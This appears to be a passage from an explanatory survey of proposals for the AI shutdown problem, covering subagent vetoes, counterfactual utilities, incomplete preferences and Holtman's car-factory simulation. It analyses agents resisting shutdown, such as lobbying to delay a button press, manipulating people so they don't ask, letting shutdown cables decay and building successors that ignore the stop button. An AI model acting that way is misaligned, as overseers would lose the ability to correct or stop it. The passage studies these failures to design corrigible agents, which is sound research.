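A comment on the post proposes combining realistic wishes with a restriction on what the agent optimises. The designers first work out how people would react to a policy p, and adjust this reaction so that people do or do not try to stop the agent. They then look for the policy q with the highest score u(q, p), where people still react as they would to p. The aim is a policy p that is its own best response, so that u(p, p) equals the largest value of u(q, p) over all q. The agent would train with people who behave realistically but would get no credit for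 changing them. The comment warns that a step towards such a policy can make the agent's policy worse, and that the search may go back and forth forever.

In a later note, *If a tree falls in the forest, and two people are around*, tailcalled repeated Soares's objection that using counterfactuals directly soon takes the agent outside the situations it was trained on, and announced a fix. Tailcalled also restated the reason for the approach, which is that people should control whether the agent stops, and because control is a causal notion, a utility function that describes it needs counterfactuals.

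### Acting on a falsehood

After talking to a colleague at MIRI, Soares reduced the proposal to a single hidden variable that determines whether the agent should shut down. The agent acts as if nothing it does can affect this variable. He and his colleagues already knew of a design of this kind, in which the agent starts acting as if the variable were "shut down" when someone presses the button, without treating the press as evidence about the variable. In tailcalled's version, the agent does treat a press as evidence, and it falsely believes that its own actions have no influence on whether people press.

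An agent that learns nothing from the button has no reason to keep it, but tailcalled's agent wants to know the hidden variable and learns it from the button, so it keeps the button working. This design requires the agent to be wrong about something it can see every day. Hudson's transformation avoids this particular mistake because it sets the agent's own response to a request without changing its predictions about people.

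tailcalled replied that this falsehood is at least not an arbitrary one. The designers choose it because a policy that acts on it scores well on B_s + V_f, and the process that trains the policy does not share the belief. One can therefore judge the design by asking whether B_s + V_f is the right thing to maximise in the real world. This is a fair reply for an agent that computes both terms with a correct model. It is weaker for a trained network, which has to go on treating people's wishes as independent of its behaviour after it has seen that they are not.

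Soares thought the proposal had "the core of a good idea in it", namely that an agent which assumes it cannot affect people's wish to shut it down sees no reason to deceive them about its purposes. But he found much of the proposal unnecessary, and it did not make him much more hopeful of a satisfying solution. He was also uneasy about the agent's false assumption, because anyone could win money from the agent by betting on how people will react when it starts to act scary. tailcalled suggested that the proposal might need to be combined with the forum user johnswentworth's idea of building the agent out of subagents.

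## Two subagents, each certain of a different button state

An agent that maximises B_s + V_f can accept a loss in one term for a larger gain in the other. In *a shutdown problem proposal*, published in January 2024, John Wentworth (the forum user johnswentworth) and David Lorell instead give the two goals to separate parts of the agent, and let either part refuse an action. They use the two-step model from the 2015 paper, in which the agent acts once before any press and once after. In the notation used so far, the two parts, or subagents, are:

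- a working subagent that maximises E[U_N | do(not pressed), observations]
- a shutdown subagent that maximises E[U_S | do(pressed), observations]

If either subagent vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Each subagent plans as if the button will end up in the state that subagent expects, whatever anyone does. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents reason well, can make binding contracts with each other, and don't escape to act on their own.

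### A morning at a glassworks

Suppose the agent runs a glassworks. In the morning the furnace is full of molten glass, and at noon people either press the stop button or don't. With invented numbers, the subagents see the agent's options like this:

| Morning's work | U_N, button set to "not pressed" | U_S, button set to "pressed" |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | 4 |
| Make small pieces, emptying the furnace as it goes | 8 | 6 |
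| Start one large piece that nobody can interrupt | 10 | 0 |
| Lock the door to the button, then make small pieces | 7 | 5 |

The shutdown subagent vetoes the large piece because 0 is worse than the 4 it gets from the default. Locking the door takes time and benefits neither subagent, since each already takes the button's state as given. So the agent makes small pieces.

The subagents also bet on whether anyone will press the button that afternoon, and whichever is right takes full control. Neither sees any risk in this, because the working subagent plans as if nobody will press the button and the shutdown subagent plans as if somebody will. The agent therefore keeps making glass if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does.

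By the no-op rule, exactly one of the two settings changes nothing on any given day. If people leave the button alone, the working subagent's 8 describes what happens and the shutdown subagent's 6 describes a shutdown that doesn't. If they press it, the reverse is true. If people press the button on one day in ten, the shutdown subagent is wrong about it on 90 percent of days, but its morning veto counts just as much.

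*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a general account of such bets. It considers a machine that serves two people who disagree about what the machine will observe. If no other policy would look better to both of them, the machine must give more weight over time to whoever predicts its observations better. If the two started with equal weights, one 90 percent sure of "not pressed" and the other 90 percent sure of "pressed", the weights would become nine to one in favor of the first person once noon passed without a press. The subagents plan with complete certainty, so the one that is wrong ends up with no weight at all.

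As a commenter on the post notes, the design closely resembles Jessica Taylor's. If the subagents can agree on lotteries between actions and leave no mutual gain unused, they maximise a weighted sum of their two expectations. Taylor's hidden die produces the same sum, but here bargaining sets q. Wentworth says much the same in a reply, where he writes that the combined agent's "probability" of a press would mostly reflect each subagent's bargaining power.

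The new design adds vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell want the working subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent gets something done. In the glassworks, a simple weighted sum would choose the uninterruptible large piece if U_N had more than three quarters of the weight. With a veto, the shutdown subagent can block that choice whatever the weights are.

### Why one ordinary set of preferences struggles

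*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why something unusual is needed, using an agent's "revealed" preferences, which we can infer from what it will pay for. Let A1 be a day on which nobody presses the button and the glassworks fills a small order, A2 a day on which nobody presses it and the glassworks fills a large order, and B a day on which people press it. We want the agent to pay to get from A1 to A2, but not to pay to move between B and either A1 or A2, in either direction.

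An ordinary utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed. If the agent won't give up anything to move between A1 and B in either direction, they must be tied, and so must A2 and B. But then A1 and A2 are also tied, and the agent has no reason to fill the large order. The behaviour we want therefore requires incomplete preferences, in which some pairs of outcomes are neither ranked nor tied.

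Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about this difficulty. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely, at no cost. An agent that prefers what follows if the button stays up will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what follows a press will try to cause it. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

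- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It looks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of what it prefers.
- Moving probability between outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

An agent could still avoid this problem if it had no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that it can rarely lack one if its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the available options. Thornley imagines an agent that lives either a short life or a long one, discovers 0 to 5 facts, and prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, because each short life can tie with at most one long one. In the other 30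 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thornley says they are making a similar point.

According to the Third Theorem, the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up in order to tamper, so the loss may not deter it. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down tomorrow or runs for one more day without discovering anything. Then it prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today followed by a shutdown, so it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. An agent without this much patience would be of little use.

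The two-subagent design avoids these results because Thornley's theorems use the agent's own probabilities. His First Theorem applies only if the agent thinks its actions change the chance of a press. The working subagent always puts that chance at 0 and the shutdown subagent always puts it at 1, so both would see sacrificing 50 facts to keep the button up as a pure waste. The drawback is that both subagents are wrong about how the button works.

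*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also argues against relying on a single reward. It takes five criteria for corrigibility from Soares and colleagues and proves that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet them all across a certain class of problems. These problems include an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. This builds in a strong incentive to tamper, so the result seems less relevant than Thornley's theorems to an ordinary stop button.

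Incomplete preferences have a problem of their own, which Wentworth calls the second level of difficulty. Suppose that in 100 days people press the button on 50, and the glassworks fills a small order on 25 and a large one on 25. An agent with incomplete preferences could cause the button to be pressed on the 25 days with small orders, then prevent presses on 25 of the days when people would have pressed it and fill large orders on those days instead. The button is still pressed on 50 days, but the other 50 all have large orders. The agent has improved the result without changing how often the button is pressed, so its lack of a preference about the button no longer keeps it from manipulating the button. Sami Petersen, whose work prompted Wentworth's post, calls this "trammelling".

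People would object strongly, since the button now goes down when they don't want it to and stays up when they do. Wentworth suspects that causality is the key to preventing this, and his later proposal builds on that idea. With the button set to "not pressed" on all 100 days, the working subagent gains nothing by arranging a press on some days and preventing one on others. The shutdown subagent gains nothing either.

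### The paperclip lottery

Wentworth and Lorell are less sure that neither subagent will try to influence the button than they are of their other claims. One commenter offered a counterexample. Somebody has entered the agent in a lottery for paperclips, which U_N values, and winning would also make the agent harder to shut down. The commenter considers three equally likely scenarios:

- People press the button, and both utilities are 0.
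- People don't press it, and both utilities are 0.
- The agent wins and gains control of the button. U_N is 6 and U_S is −6.

The subagents have to agree in advance on what to do with the button if the agent wins. The table compares the commenter's calculation, which conditions on the button, with one that sets the button. For the second calculation, we assume the utilities in each scenario stay the same whichever way the button is set.

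| Plan if the agent wins | U_N given "not pressed" | U_S given "pressed" | U_N, button set | U_S, button set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents condition on the button state, both want to leave the button unpressed after a win. The win then counts toward the working subagent's average, which it raises, instead of the shutdown subagent's, which it would lower. This is the same incentive as in the mechanical arm example, except that two subagents with opposite interests now share it. If the subagents set the button state instead, each averages over all three scenarios under either plan, so neither cares which plan the agent follows.

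Wentworth replied that, from a subagent's point of view, there is no scenario in which the agent controls the button. The commenter agreed that the example had assumed ordinary conditioning, and couldn't find a similar flaw when the button's state was set by intervention instead.

Setting the button removes any reason to tamper with it for its own sake, but an outsider could supply one. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility for bets with agents that have a correct model of the button. A simple payment would also be enough. Suppose a customer who wants his order finished offers fuel that burns better and is safer to leave unattended, on condition that the agent locks the door to the button. Both subagents agree even if the fuel is worth only slightly more to each than the time lost, because each is certain of the button's state and so thinks locking the door won't affect it.

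### Evidence against the setting

A few minutes before noon, the working subagent sees the foreman hurrying towards the button. Its calculation is supposed to use this observation while also holding the button at "not pressed". A commenter asked how a subagent could reason in a world it believes is contradictory. Wentworth answered that every causal decision theorist acts on an altered model instead of its actual beliefs, but admitted that he hadn't fully worked out how this applies to the new design.

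The three-step recipe for counterfactuals removes the contradiction because the subagent first infers that the foreman is alarmed and only then sets the button. Suppose the subagent instead set the button first and then conditioned on its observations. If a perfectly reliable light comes on whenever the button goes down, seeing it lit would have probability zero in the working subagent's model, and the subagent's expected utility would be undefined. With a less reliable light, the subagent would conclude that the light was faulty.

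In the two-step model this matters little after noon, because the bet has already decided which subagent is in control, and the loser's contract only needs to depend on the real button. Before noon, though, the three-step method brings back Taylor's problem with the bombs. The working subagent may spend resources to calm the foreman in case he fetches a hammer when the button doesn't go down, and the shutdown subagent has no reason to object unless it expects to do worse than under the default. Wentworth and Lorell's argument covers influence on the button, but not on what people do if it seems to fail.

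Thornley commented that it may be hard to keep the subagents so badly mistaken about the chance of a shutdown, and that the mistake might distort their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed. Another commenter suggested that the 2015 paper was meant to get its results from the utility function alone, leaving the agent's beliefs correct. This may be easier to maintain, but it doesn't improve the agent's decisions. In Taylor's die example, an agent with correct probabilities and an odd utility function makes the same losing bets.

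### One subagent for each possible time of pressing

A real button has to work all day. If the two subagents settled their bet at nine o'clock and nobody had pressed by then, the working subagent would control the agent from then on, and a press at noon would have no effect.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore propose one subagent for each time at which people might first press the button, plus one for "never". The "never" subagent maximises U_N with the button set to "not pressed" throughout. The subagent for time T maximises U_S with the button set to "not pressed" before T and "pressed" at T.

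Suppose people can press the button at nine, noon or three, and they first press it at noon. At nine the button stays up, so the nine o'clock subagent loses its bet, while the settings of the other three still match everything that has happened. At noon the button goes down, which refutes the "never" and three o'clock subagents, and the noon subagent takes control. Each setting changes nothing until it first differs from what people do, and only the noon subagent's setting matches what they do throughout.

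The same construction could in principle cover any instructions, with one subagent for each sequence that people might give. A commenter objected that this would require too many subagents. Twenty possible times for a first press require 21 subagents, but a yes-or-no instruction at each of twenty times requires more than a million. If each subagent independently had a 1 percent chance of vetoing a plan, 21 subagents would block about 19 percent of plans, and a million would block practically all of them.

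Someone replied that vetoes would not be independent, because subagents for neighbouring times want nearly the same things. This works well for the stop button, where the subagents for 12:00 and 12:01 would rarely disagree. It works less well for instructions in general, since "bake a cake" and "build a power station" have little in common even when people give them close together.

### Vetoes and the default action

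The shutdown subagent accepts small pieces of glass only because the furnace starts out full. If the furnace started out cold, doing nothing would be the best preparation for a shutdown, with a U_S of 7, while lighting it to make small pieces would still give 6. The shutdown subagent would veto all work, and the agent would stand idle every day. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the proposal's shortcomings and note that if the default is to do nothing, U_S has to make some useful action better than doing nothing. One commenter thought that choosing a default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

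Another commenter suggested adding an action that does nothing and gives the shutdown subagent an extra reward of 1. In the cold glassworks, this action would be worth 8 to the shutdown subagent. The subagents could then agree to toss a coin each morning, making small pieces on heads and resting for the extra reward on tails. The shutdown subagent would get 7 on average, the same as from the default, and the agent would work half the time.

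Raising the reward to 9 would let the agent work nine days in ten. But the working subagent can also use the reward to get the shutdown subagent's consent to other things. With a reward of 99, the working subagent would do best by resting about one day in fifteen and starting the uninterruptible large piece on the other days. The shutdown subagent would agree, because its average would still be 7. The reward has to be large enough to permit work but small enough to keep the veto meaningful, and the right size depends on the situation.

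Vetoes also let the subagents threaten each other. Suppose the furnace is full again and the agent can also work very slowly, which is worth 3 to the working subagent and 9 to the shutdown subagent. If the shutdown subagent first announces that it will veto everything else, the working subagent does better to accept and get 3 than to refuse and get 0. If the working subagent first announces that it will veto everything except small pieces, the shutdown subagent does better to accept and get 6 than to refuse and get 4. If both announce at once and keep their word, the agent does nothing.

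A commenter raised this problem and doubted that designers could give one subagent more bargaining power when each can block everything. The commenter suggested unequal computing power, vetoes that sometimes fail, and fixed expectations about how the other subagents will respond, but found faults in all three. An arbitrator would avoid the bargaining if it considered only actions at least as good as the default for both subagents and picked the one with the highest weighted sum of their utilities. The designers would then have to choose the weights, as they choose q in Taylor's scheme.

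Thornley also worried that the shutdown subagent would block long-term investments. In his example, an investment loses 1 unit now and brings 10 in every later period, while the default brings nothing. The shutdown subagent vetoes the investment because it is certain of a shutdown in the second period and so expects only the initial loss.

Wentworth replied that the 1 and the 10s are units of U_N, and that the investment's value under U_S could be entirely different. This answers the example as stated, because the shutdown subagent's preferences don't depend on U_N. But many investments also make an early shutdown worse. A half-built furnace is more dangerous to abandon than an empty yard, so a shutdown subagent that prefers safe sites would veto building one unless the plan included a safety measure to compensate. With one subagent per pressing time, the plan would have to satisfy all of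 them, including the one that expects a shutdown tomorrow, however unlikely that shutdown really was.

### Incomplete preferences and requests as evidence

Thornley's own solution uses agents with incomplete preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, a forum post he later replaced with another, he proposes agents that have no preference between lives of different lengths. They also follow a rule he calls Timestep Dominance. The agent must prefer one option to another if it is at least as good conditional on shutdown at each possible time, and better conditional on shutdown at some time.

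Thornley gives an example in his comments on Wentworth's post. Leaving the button alone brings 1 unit in the first period, and blocking it brings 0 because blocking takes effort. Either way, the agent gets 2 units in the second period if it is still running. Leaving the button alone is therefore better by 1 to 0 if shutdown comes after one period, and by 3 to 2 if it comes after two. So the agent leaves the button alone, however much longer blocking it would keep the agent running. Thornley argues that trammelling can't undo this, since it only creates preferences where the agent had none and doesn't reverse existing ones.

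This comparison is much like a vote among subagents for different pressing times, except that Thornley conditions on the time of shutdown instead of setting it. This matters for the mechanical arm. Suppose the agent earns nothing in the first period and is paid for the coin toss in the second, and people press the button half the time for unrelated reasons. A free arm that also presses the button on tails doesn't change the agent's expected earnings given an early shutdown, but raises them given a later one, as in the 2015 model. Read literally, Timestep Dominance would require the agent to build the arm. If building it reduced first-period earnings by 1 unit, neither option would dominate and the rule would leave the choice open. Two subagents that set the button would gain nothing from the arm, so they would refuse to give up a unit for it.

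*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths. Their agents collect coins in a small grid and can extend the game by moving onto a button. The researchers measure neutrality by the entropy of the game's length. An agent scores 1 bit if it makes short and long games equally likely, and about 0.47 if it chooses the long game 90 percent of the time. Wentworth warns that choosing at random is not the same as refusing to give something up to get either outcome, which is what a stop button requires. Thornley hypothesizes that training agents to choose at random will also produce this refusal. Thorstad objects that such solutions make agents perform worse, and questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify that loss.

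He also disputes what the First Theorem shows about catastrophes. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent that prefers to keep running might similarly prefer to stop once somebody asks. The request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the button after a request, so it may violate Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering in itself.

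*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also makes the agent's payoff depend on how well it satisfies a person's preferences. In its model, the person's message includes a shutdown variable, equal to 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "carry on". The agent can block a shutdown by setting the variable to 0 or cause one by setting it to 1. It sets the variable in reality and not just in a calculation, but by the no-op rule, setting it to 0 still changes something only if the person has asked for a shutdown.

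Thorstad's agent learns from a request by considering why people made it. The shutdown subagent plans for a button press that has no cause, so it learns nothing from the press about whether continuing would be dangerous. An agent that cares about people's reasons loses information this way. But Thornley wants a stop button mainly in case training fails to produce an agent that cares about those reasons. He also doubts that anyone could currently verify that an agent's aversion to tampering was general and strong enough to rely on. An agent might have learned not to block the button but still be willing to build a decoy.

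## Shutdown equipment that is never used

An agent can leave its stop button alone and still let the equipment the button depends on deteriorate. Suppose the glassworks has a second furnace across the yard, and a cable whose only use is to carry the stop signal to it. When people press the button, both furnaces cool down safely if the cable works, but the second furnace keeps burning with nobody in charge if the cable has corroded. Maintaining the cable lowers U_N by 1 unit, and a working cable raises U_S by 100 units.

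### What the cable is worth to each agent

The calculations below assume that normal operation yields 50 units of U_N without upkeep and 49 with it. A shutdown yields 0 units of U_S if the cable is broken and 100 if it works. Upkeep doesn't affect whether anyone presses the button.

Let p be the probability of a press. An agent that weights each branch by its real probability gains 100p from maintaining the cable and loses 1 − p, so it maintains the cable only if p is greater than 1/101. If people press the button once in 1,000 days, it lets the cable corrode. This agent also still has a reason to tamper with the button, because when the cable works, it gets 100 from a press and 49 from a normal day.

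The correction term in the 2015 model removes the agent's reason to tamper, but also its reason to maintain the shutdown equipment. Without upkeep, the term is 50 − 0 = 50, so a shutdown is worth 0 + 50 = 50 to the agent. With upkeep, the term is 49 − 100 = −51, so a shutdown is worth 100 − 51 = 49. Upkeep therefore loses the agent 1 unit whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that, in general, if one action is better than another by any amount under U_N, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is under U_S.

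Their example is an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely after the shutdown button is pressed takes a little extra time, and the agent won't spend it. The designers can't fix this by increasing the penalty for runaway machinery in U_S, because the correction term offsets the penalty.

The result follows from a strict reading of the fifth requirement. The fourth requirement demands that an agent give up some U_N to stay stoppable, which it cannot do if it acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press. Soares and colleagues point out this tension and ask how much an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour. They reject the answer "at all costs", since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

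A counterfactual term with a fixed weight gives a definite answer. Suppose the agent maximises

- (1 − w) × E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + w × E[U_S | do(pressed)].

The agent now gains 100w from upkeep and loses 1 − w, so it maintains the equipment if w is greater than 1/101. The real probability of a press doesn't appear in the formula.

| How the agent scores its actions | Gain from upkeep | When it pays for the cable |
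|---|---|---|
| Each branch by its real probability p | 101p − 1 | If p is greater than 1/101 |
| U_N, conditioning on "not pressed" | −1 | Never |
| Fixed weight w on the imagined press | 101w − 1 | If w is greater than 1/101 |

Even if nobody ever presses the button, the agent gives up some U_N for the cable because of shutdowns that never happen, just as tailcalled's agent gives up some V on Monday to keep its button usable. Taylor's hidden die leads to the same choice, with w = 1 − q.

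The weight also limits how much U_N the agent will give up for the cable. The limit is 100w / (1 − w), which is about 11 units if w is 0.1 and 100 units if w is 1/2. Suppose a first inspection would raise the cable's reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent, a second would raise it to 99.99 percent, and each would lower U_N by 0.2 units. With w at 1/2, the agent orders the first inspection, which adds 0.9 units of U_S, but not the second, which adds 0.09.

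In the design with two subagents and vetoes, the shutdown subagent's ability to get the cable maintained depends on the default action. If the cable stays sound while the agent does nothing, the shutdown subagent can veto any plan that neglects the cable. If the cable also corrodes while the agent does nothing, the default is no better for the shutdown subagent than neglect, so it has to bargain for the upkeep.

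Two more recent designs fail the test in their basic forms. Hudson's 2025 agent scores each action as if it would refuse any shutdown request, so upkeep lowers its score by 1 unit, and the 0.1 bonus for accepting a request is too small to make up for this. Thornley's Timestep Dominance compares options given a shutdown at each possible time. If the agent values only what it earns before the shutdown, upkeep leaves it 1 unit worse off in every comparison, so the rule requires it to neglect the cable.

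### Which variable the calculation sets

The button press is one step in a sequence. People come to want a shutdown, they push the button, the button goes down, the cable carries the signal, and a valve closes at the furnace. Setting a variable cuts it off from its causes, so the agent has a reason to maintain what lies between the variable and the shutdown, but not what comes before the variable.

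If the calculation sets the button's state, the agent will maintain the cable but let the button rust. When a commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent in Wentworth's design would object if the agent removed the button, Wentworth confirmed that it would not. The button is therefore safe only as long as the working subagent has no reason to remove it. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the agent has no particular reason to care if its actions happen to kill the people who operate the button.

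Setting the variable for whether people want to press the button, as tailcalled does with B_s, also protects the button and people's access to it. Suppose the button has rusted solid and people are hammering on it. An agent scored on their wish to press has to count the furnace as still burning, as with the locked doors on Tuesday. If the calculation instead sets the button to "pressed", the agent gets credit for a shutdown that people cannot bring about, because the real button is stuck.

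A designer can also set a variable too late in the causal chain. One commenter worried that Wentworth's subagents would tamper with the signal that reports the button's state. The commenter argued that if the designers set the signal instead, the agent would expect the signal to arrive anyway, and so would make copies of itself without the part that transmits it. Wentworth answered that when the button is the variable being set, both subagents want an accurate reading, since each is certain that the reading will favour it.

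| Variable that the calculation sets | What the agent has a reason to maintain | What it has no reason to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| People's wish to stop the agent | Access to the button, the button, the cable, the valve | People's understanding of what the agent is doing |
| The button's state | The cable, the valve | The button and access to it |
| The signal at the furnace | The valve | The cable, the button and access to it |

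Even people's wish has causes, and setting the wish gives the agent no reason to look after those.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set the shutdown request that a person makes and add separate conditions for what comes before it. In their model, a shutdown counts only if the system and all its subagents have stopped. If nobody ever makes a request, a system that would decide to obey but has a broken cable to one of its machines still fails their test of obedience, although it is obedient "on distribution".

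The person is vigilant if she asks for a shutdown whenever she should expect, from what she can observe, that continuing will be worse for her than stopping. She may ask more often than necessary, so someone who always asks is vigilant. The third condition, caution, rules out a system that makes itself indispensable. If the glassworks also heated a hospital, stopping it could be so harmful that a vigilant person would never ask. A system is cautious if shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the person, where 0 is a neutral outcome. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

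Such a system provably benefits the person. When stopping is better, she asks the system to stop and it does, so by the no-op rule her utility is what it would have been if the calculation had set the system to "shut down". Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least that of a shutdown, and caution guarantees that a shutdown's expected utility is not negative.

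Another of their results shows why shutdown equipment has to work even if nobody uses it. They call a system non-obstructive if the person would still do at least as well as under a shutdown after changing her mind and her behaviour. They show that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that leaves vigilance intact. To prove that obedience is necessary, they take a situation in which the system would ignore a request, even if nobody makes one there. They then imagine a person who does make a request there and suffers a loss when the system ignores it. They can make this loss as large as they like, so a single hidden failure is enough to break the guarantee of non-obstruction.

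A system could also shut down at the right times without obeying anyone. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user in a way that reveals what she really wants, then does the opposite of what she says. They call this policy "shutdown aligned" because it stops whenever she would want it to. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, her utility under this policy would be −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown. Such a system could neglect its stop button until the button no longer worked, and still be just as shutdown aligned.

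According to Carey and Everitt, utility indifference, the method of the 2015 paper, can guarantee obedience only on distribution. Even that requires that the system's first action, which it chooses for its normal goal alone, happens to leave it able to shut down. Neglecting the cable violates this condition. Causal indifference, which sets the request, requires only that some obedient policy exists, so it leads the system to avoid building subagents that can't be stopped.

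Their proof for causal indifference uses a shutdown utility of −k if the system fails to stop and 0 otherwise. The penalty k must exceed 2η divided by the probability that the system fails to stop when asked, where η is the maximum utility from the normal goal. If η is 50, k must be more than 100 for a cable that is certain to fail, and more than 100,000 for one that fails one time in 1,000. But since upkeep reduces utility by only 1, penalties just above 1 and 1,000 would be enough in these two cases.

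Both results assume that an indifferent system leaves people vigilant, but Carey and Everitt give an example in which it doesn't. A person prefers shutdown half the time, and a system can manipulate her so that she sometimes fails to ask for it. Under either kind of indifference, the system manipulates her before she makes any request and then obeys whatever she says, so the link from her request to the shutdown works perfectly. Her expected utility is still −1/4, so she would have done no worse by shutting the system down.

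Their own algorithm turns the three conditions into constraints. The system pursues its normal goal as well as it can among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. The advantage over a fixed weight is that a constrained agent would refuse to run a hot pipe through the cable, however much U_N it could gain. With w at 1/2, an agent would do so for 1,000 extra units of U_N, because it would lose only 100 units of U_S.

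However, the constraint requires obedience with probability 1, and no real cable is that reliable. Designers would have to accept a threshold such as 99.9 percent, which would also set the point at which the agent has done enough. The other two constraints are harder to write down because they refer to the person's true utility. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who knew it could simply have the system maximise it. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and penalties for large or irreversible effects.

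### Holtman's car factory and unstoppable successors

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) claims to meet all five of the 2015 requirements, including the one about successors. Its running example is an agent that runs a car factory. In each of 25 time steps, the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1, while a petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. People will press the button after step 6, but in any step the agent can build one car fewer and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

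Holtman simulated an agent that predicts this small world perfectly. It always switched to electric cars after the button was pressed, but if it had any power to lobby, it lobbied to postpone the press. When each round of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the agent lobbied in every second step from the sixth onwards, and nobody pressed the button during the factory's lifetime. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, this agent earns 480, compared with 310 for an agent that doesn't lobby.

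Raising the post-press value of an electric car to exactly 2 stopped the agent from lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Holtman uses Armstrong's technique, as the 2015 paper does, so the agent computes the balancing amount itself. He claims to prove that the resulting safety layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". He also claims to prove that the agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key elements, which is the kind of incentive an agent needs to keep its cable in repair.

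Wentworth spent about an hour on the paper and concluded that the method basically doesn't work. He argued that before anyone presses the button, the agent acts as if it would pursue its normal goal forever. A successor that ignores the button will achieve more of that goal after a press than one that obeys it, so the agent will prefer to build a successor that ignores it. He proposed a test with two machines, one that makes a petrol car at every step whatever happens, and one that makes petrol cars until people press the button and then switches to electric ones.

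With Holtman's rewards, 25 steps and a press after step 6, the machines compare as follows:

| How the agent values the cars | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rewards throughout, although people press the button | 50 | 31 |
| Normal rewards, with the button held at "not pressed" | 50 | 50 |
| Rewards that change when people press the button | −26 | 31 |

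Wentworth's objection corresponds to the first row, where the agent foresees the press but still values petrol cars at 2. If the agent holds the button at "not pressed" in its calculation, as in the second row, the machines behave identically and the agent is indifferent between them.

A commenter who defended Holtman agreed that the first version of the agent in the paper is indifferent between successors that can be stopped and ones that can't, but said that a later version corrects this. The commenter also pointed out that the agent in Holtman's simulator could create successors that resist shutdown and did not, so if Wentworth was right, the simulation or its encoding of the problem had to contain an error. The commenter offered to program any counterexample Wentworth could describe, and Wentworth answered with the two machines. He maintained that the agent would actively prefer the one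 that ignores the button, though he was less sure about the later version. The exchange did not settle the question.

The simulation is better evidence than an hour's reading, but it covers only the choices that Holtman programmed. Indifference would not be enough for the glassworks either. An agent that is indifferent between two successors builds the one that takes fewer resources, so if a stop switch takes any resources at all, the agent builds the successor without one. Holtman notes in the paper's second version that a later work of his describes an agent that meets all the requirements and is still less corrigible than one would like.

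### A separate goal for the switch

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which appeared in a workshop volume in February 2026, makes preserving access to the off switch a separate goal. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five goals, in decreasing order of weight: waiting for people's approval, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The task reward is bounded, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no task reward can make up for giving up access to the switch. The agent would therefore refuse the offer of 1,000 units for cutting the cable.

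The switch counts as functional in a given state if the agent's waiting and a person's replying "off" would lead to a shutdown. This is a counterfactual about the person's reply, and it affects the score even if nobody ever gives that reply. The second goal compares the probability that the switch is functional after the agent's action with the probability if the agent had done nothing. It subtracts the size of the difference:

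- U₂ = −| P(functional if the agent does nothing) − P(functional after the agent's action) |

If the agent cuts a fully reliable cable between the button and itself, the probability drops from 1 to 0 and U₂ is −1. But the formula also penalises improvements. Suppose the cable loses 1 percent of its reliability in every step without upkeep. Letting it decay scores 0, because it would also decay if the agent did nothing, while upkeep scores −0.01. Each step's comparison starts from the current state, so after 100 steps without upkeep the cable works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the agent has never incurred a penalty.

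Nayebi says the goal is meant to preserve access to the switch rather than maximise it, which keeps the agent from adding safeguards endlessly. This works well if someone else maintains the cable, since it then stays sound when the agent does nothing. If only the agent can maintain it, the formula discourages the repairs that Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make.

Successors are corrigible largely by definition. The agent creates new agents through an action called "spawn". For the main theorem about many rounds, Nayebi defines this action so that every new agent inherits all five goals. Designers could enforce this for copies of the agent. But an agent might write the software for heavy machinery without "spawning" anything, and the definition leaves open whether such software counts as a new agent.

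The theorem also assumes a very short-sighted agent. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further round and M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted task reward. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while M is more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be less than 1/10. Such an agent values 100 units three rounds from now at less than 0.1 units today, so it would not spend 1 unit on upkeep to get them.

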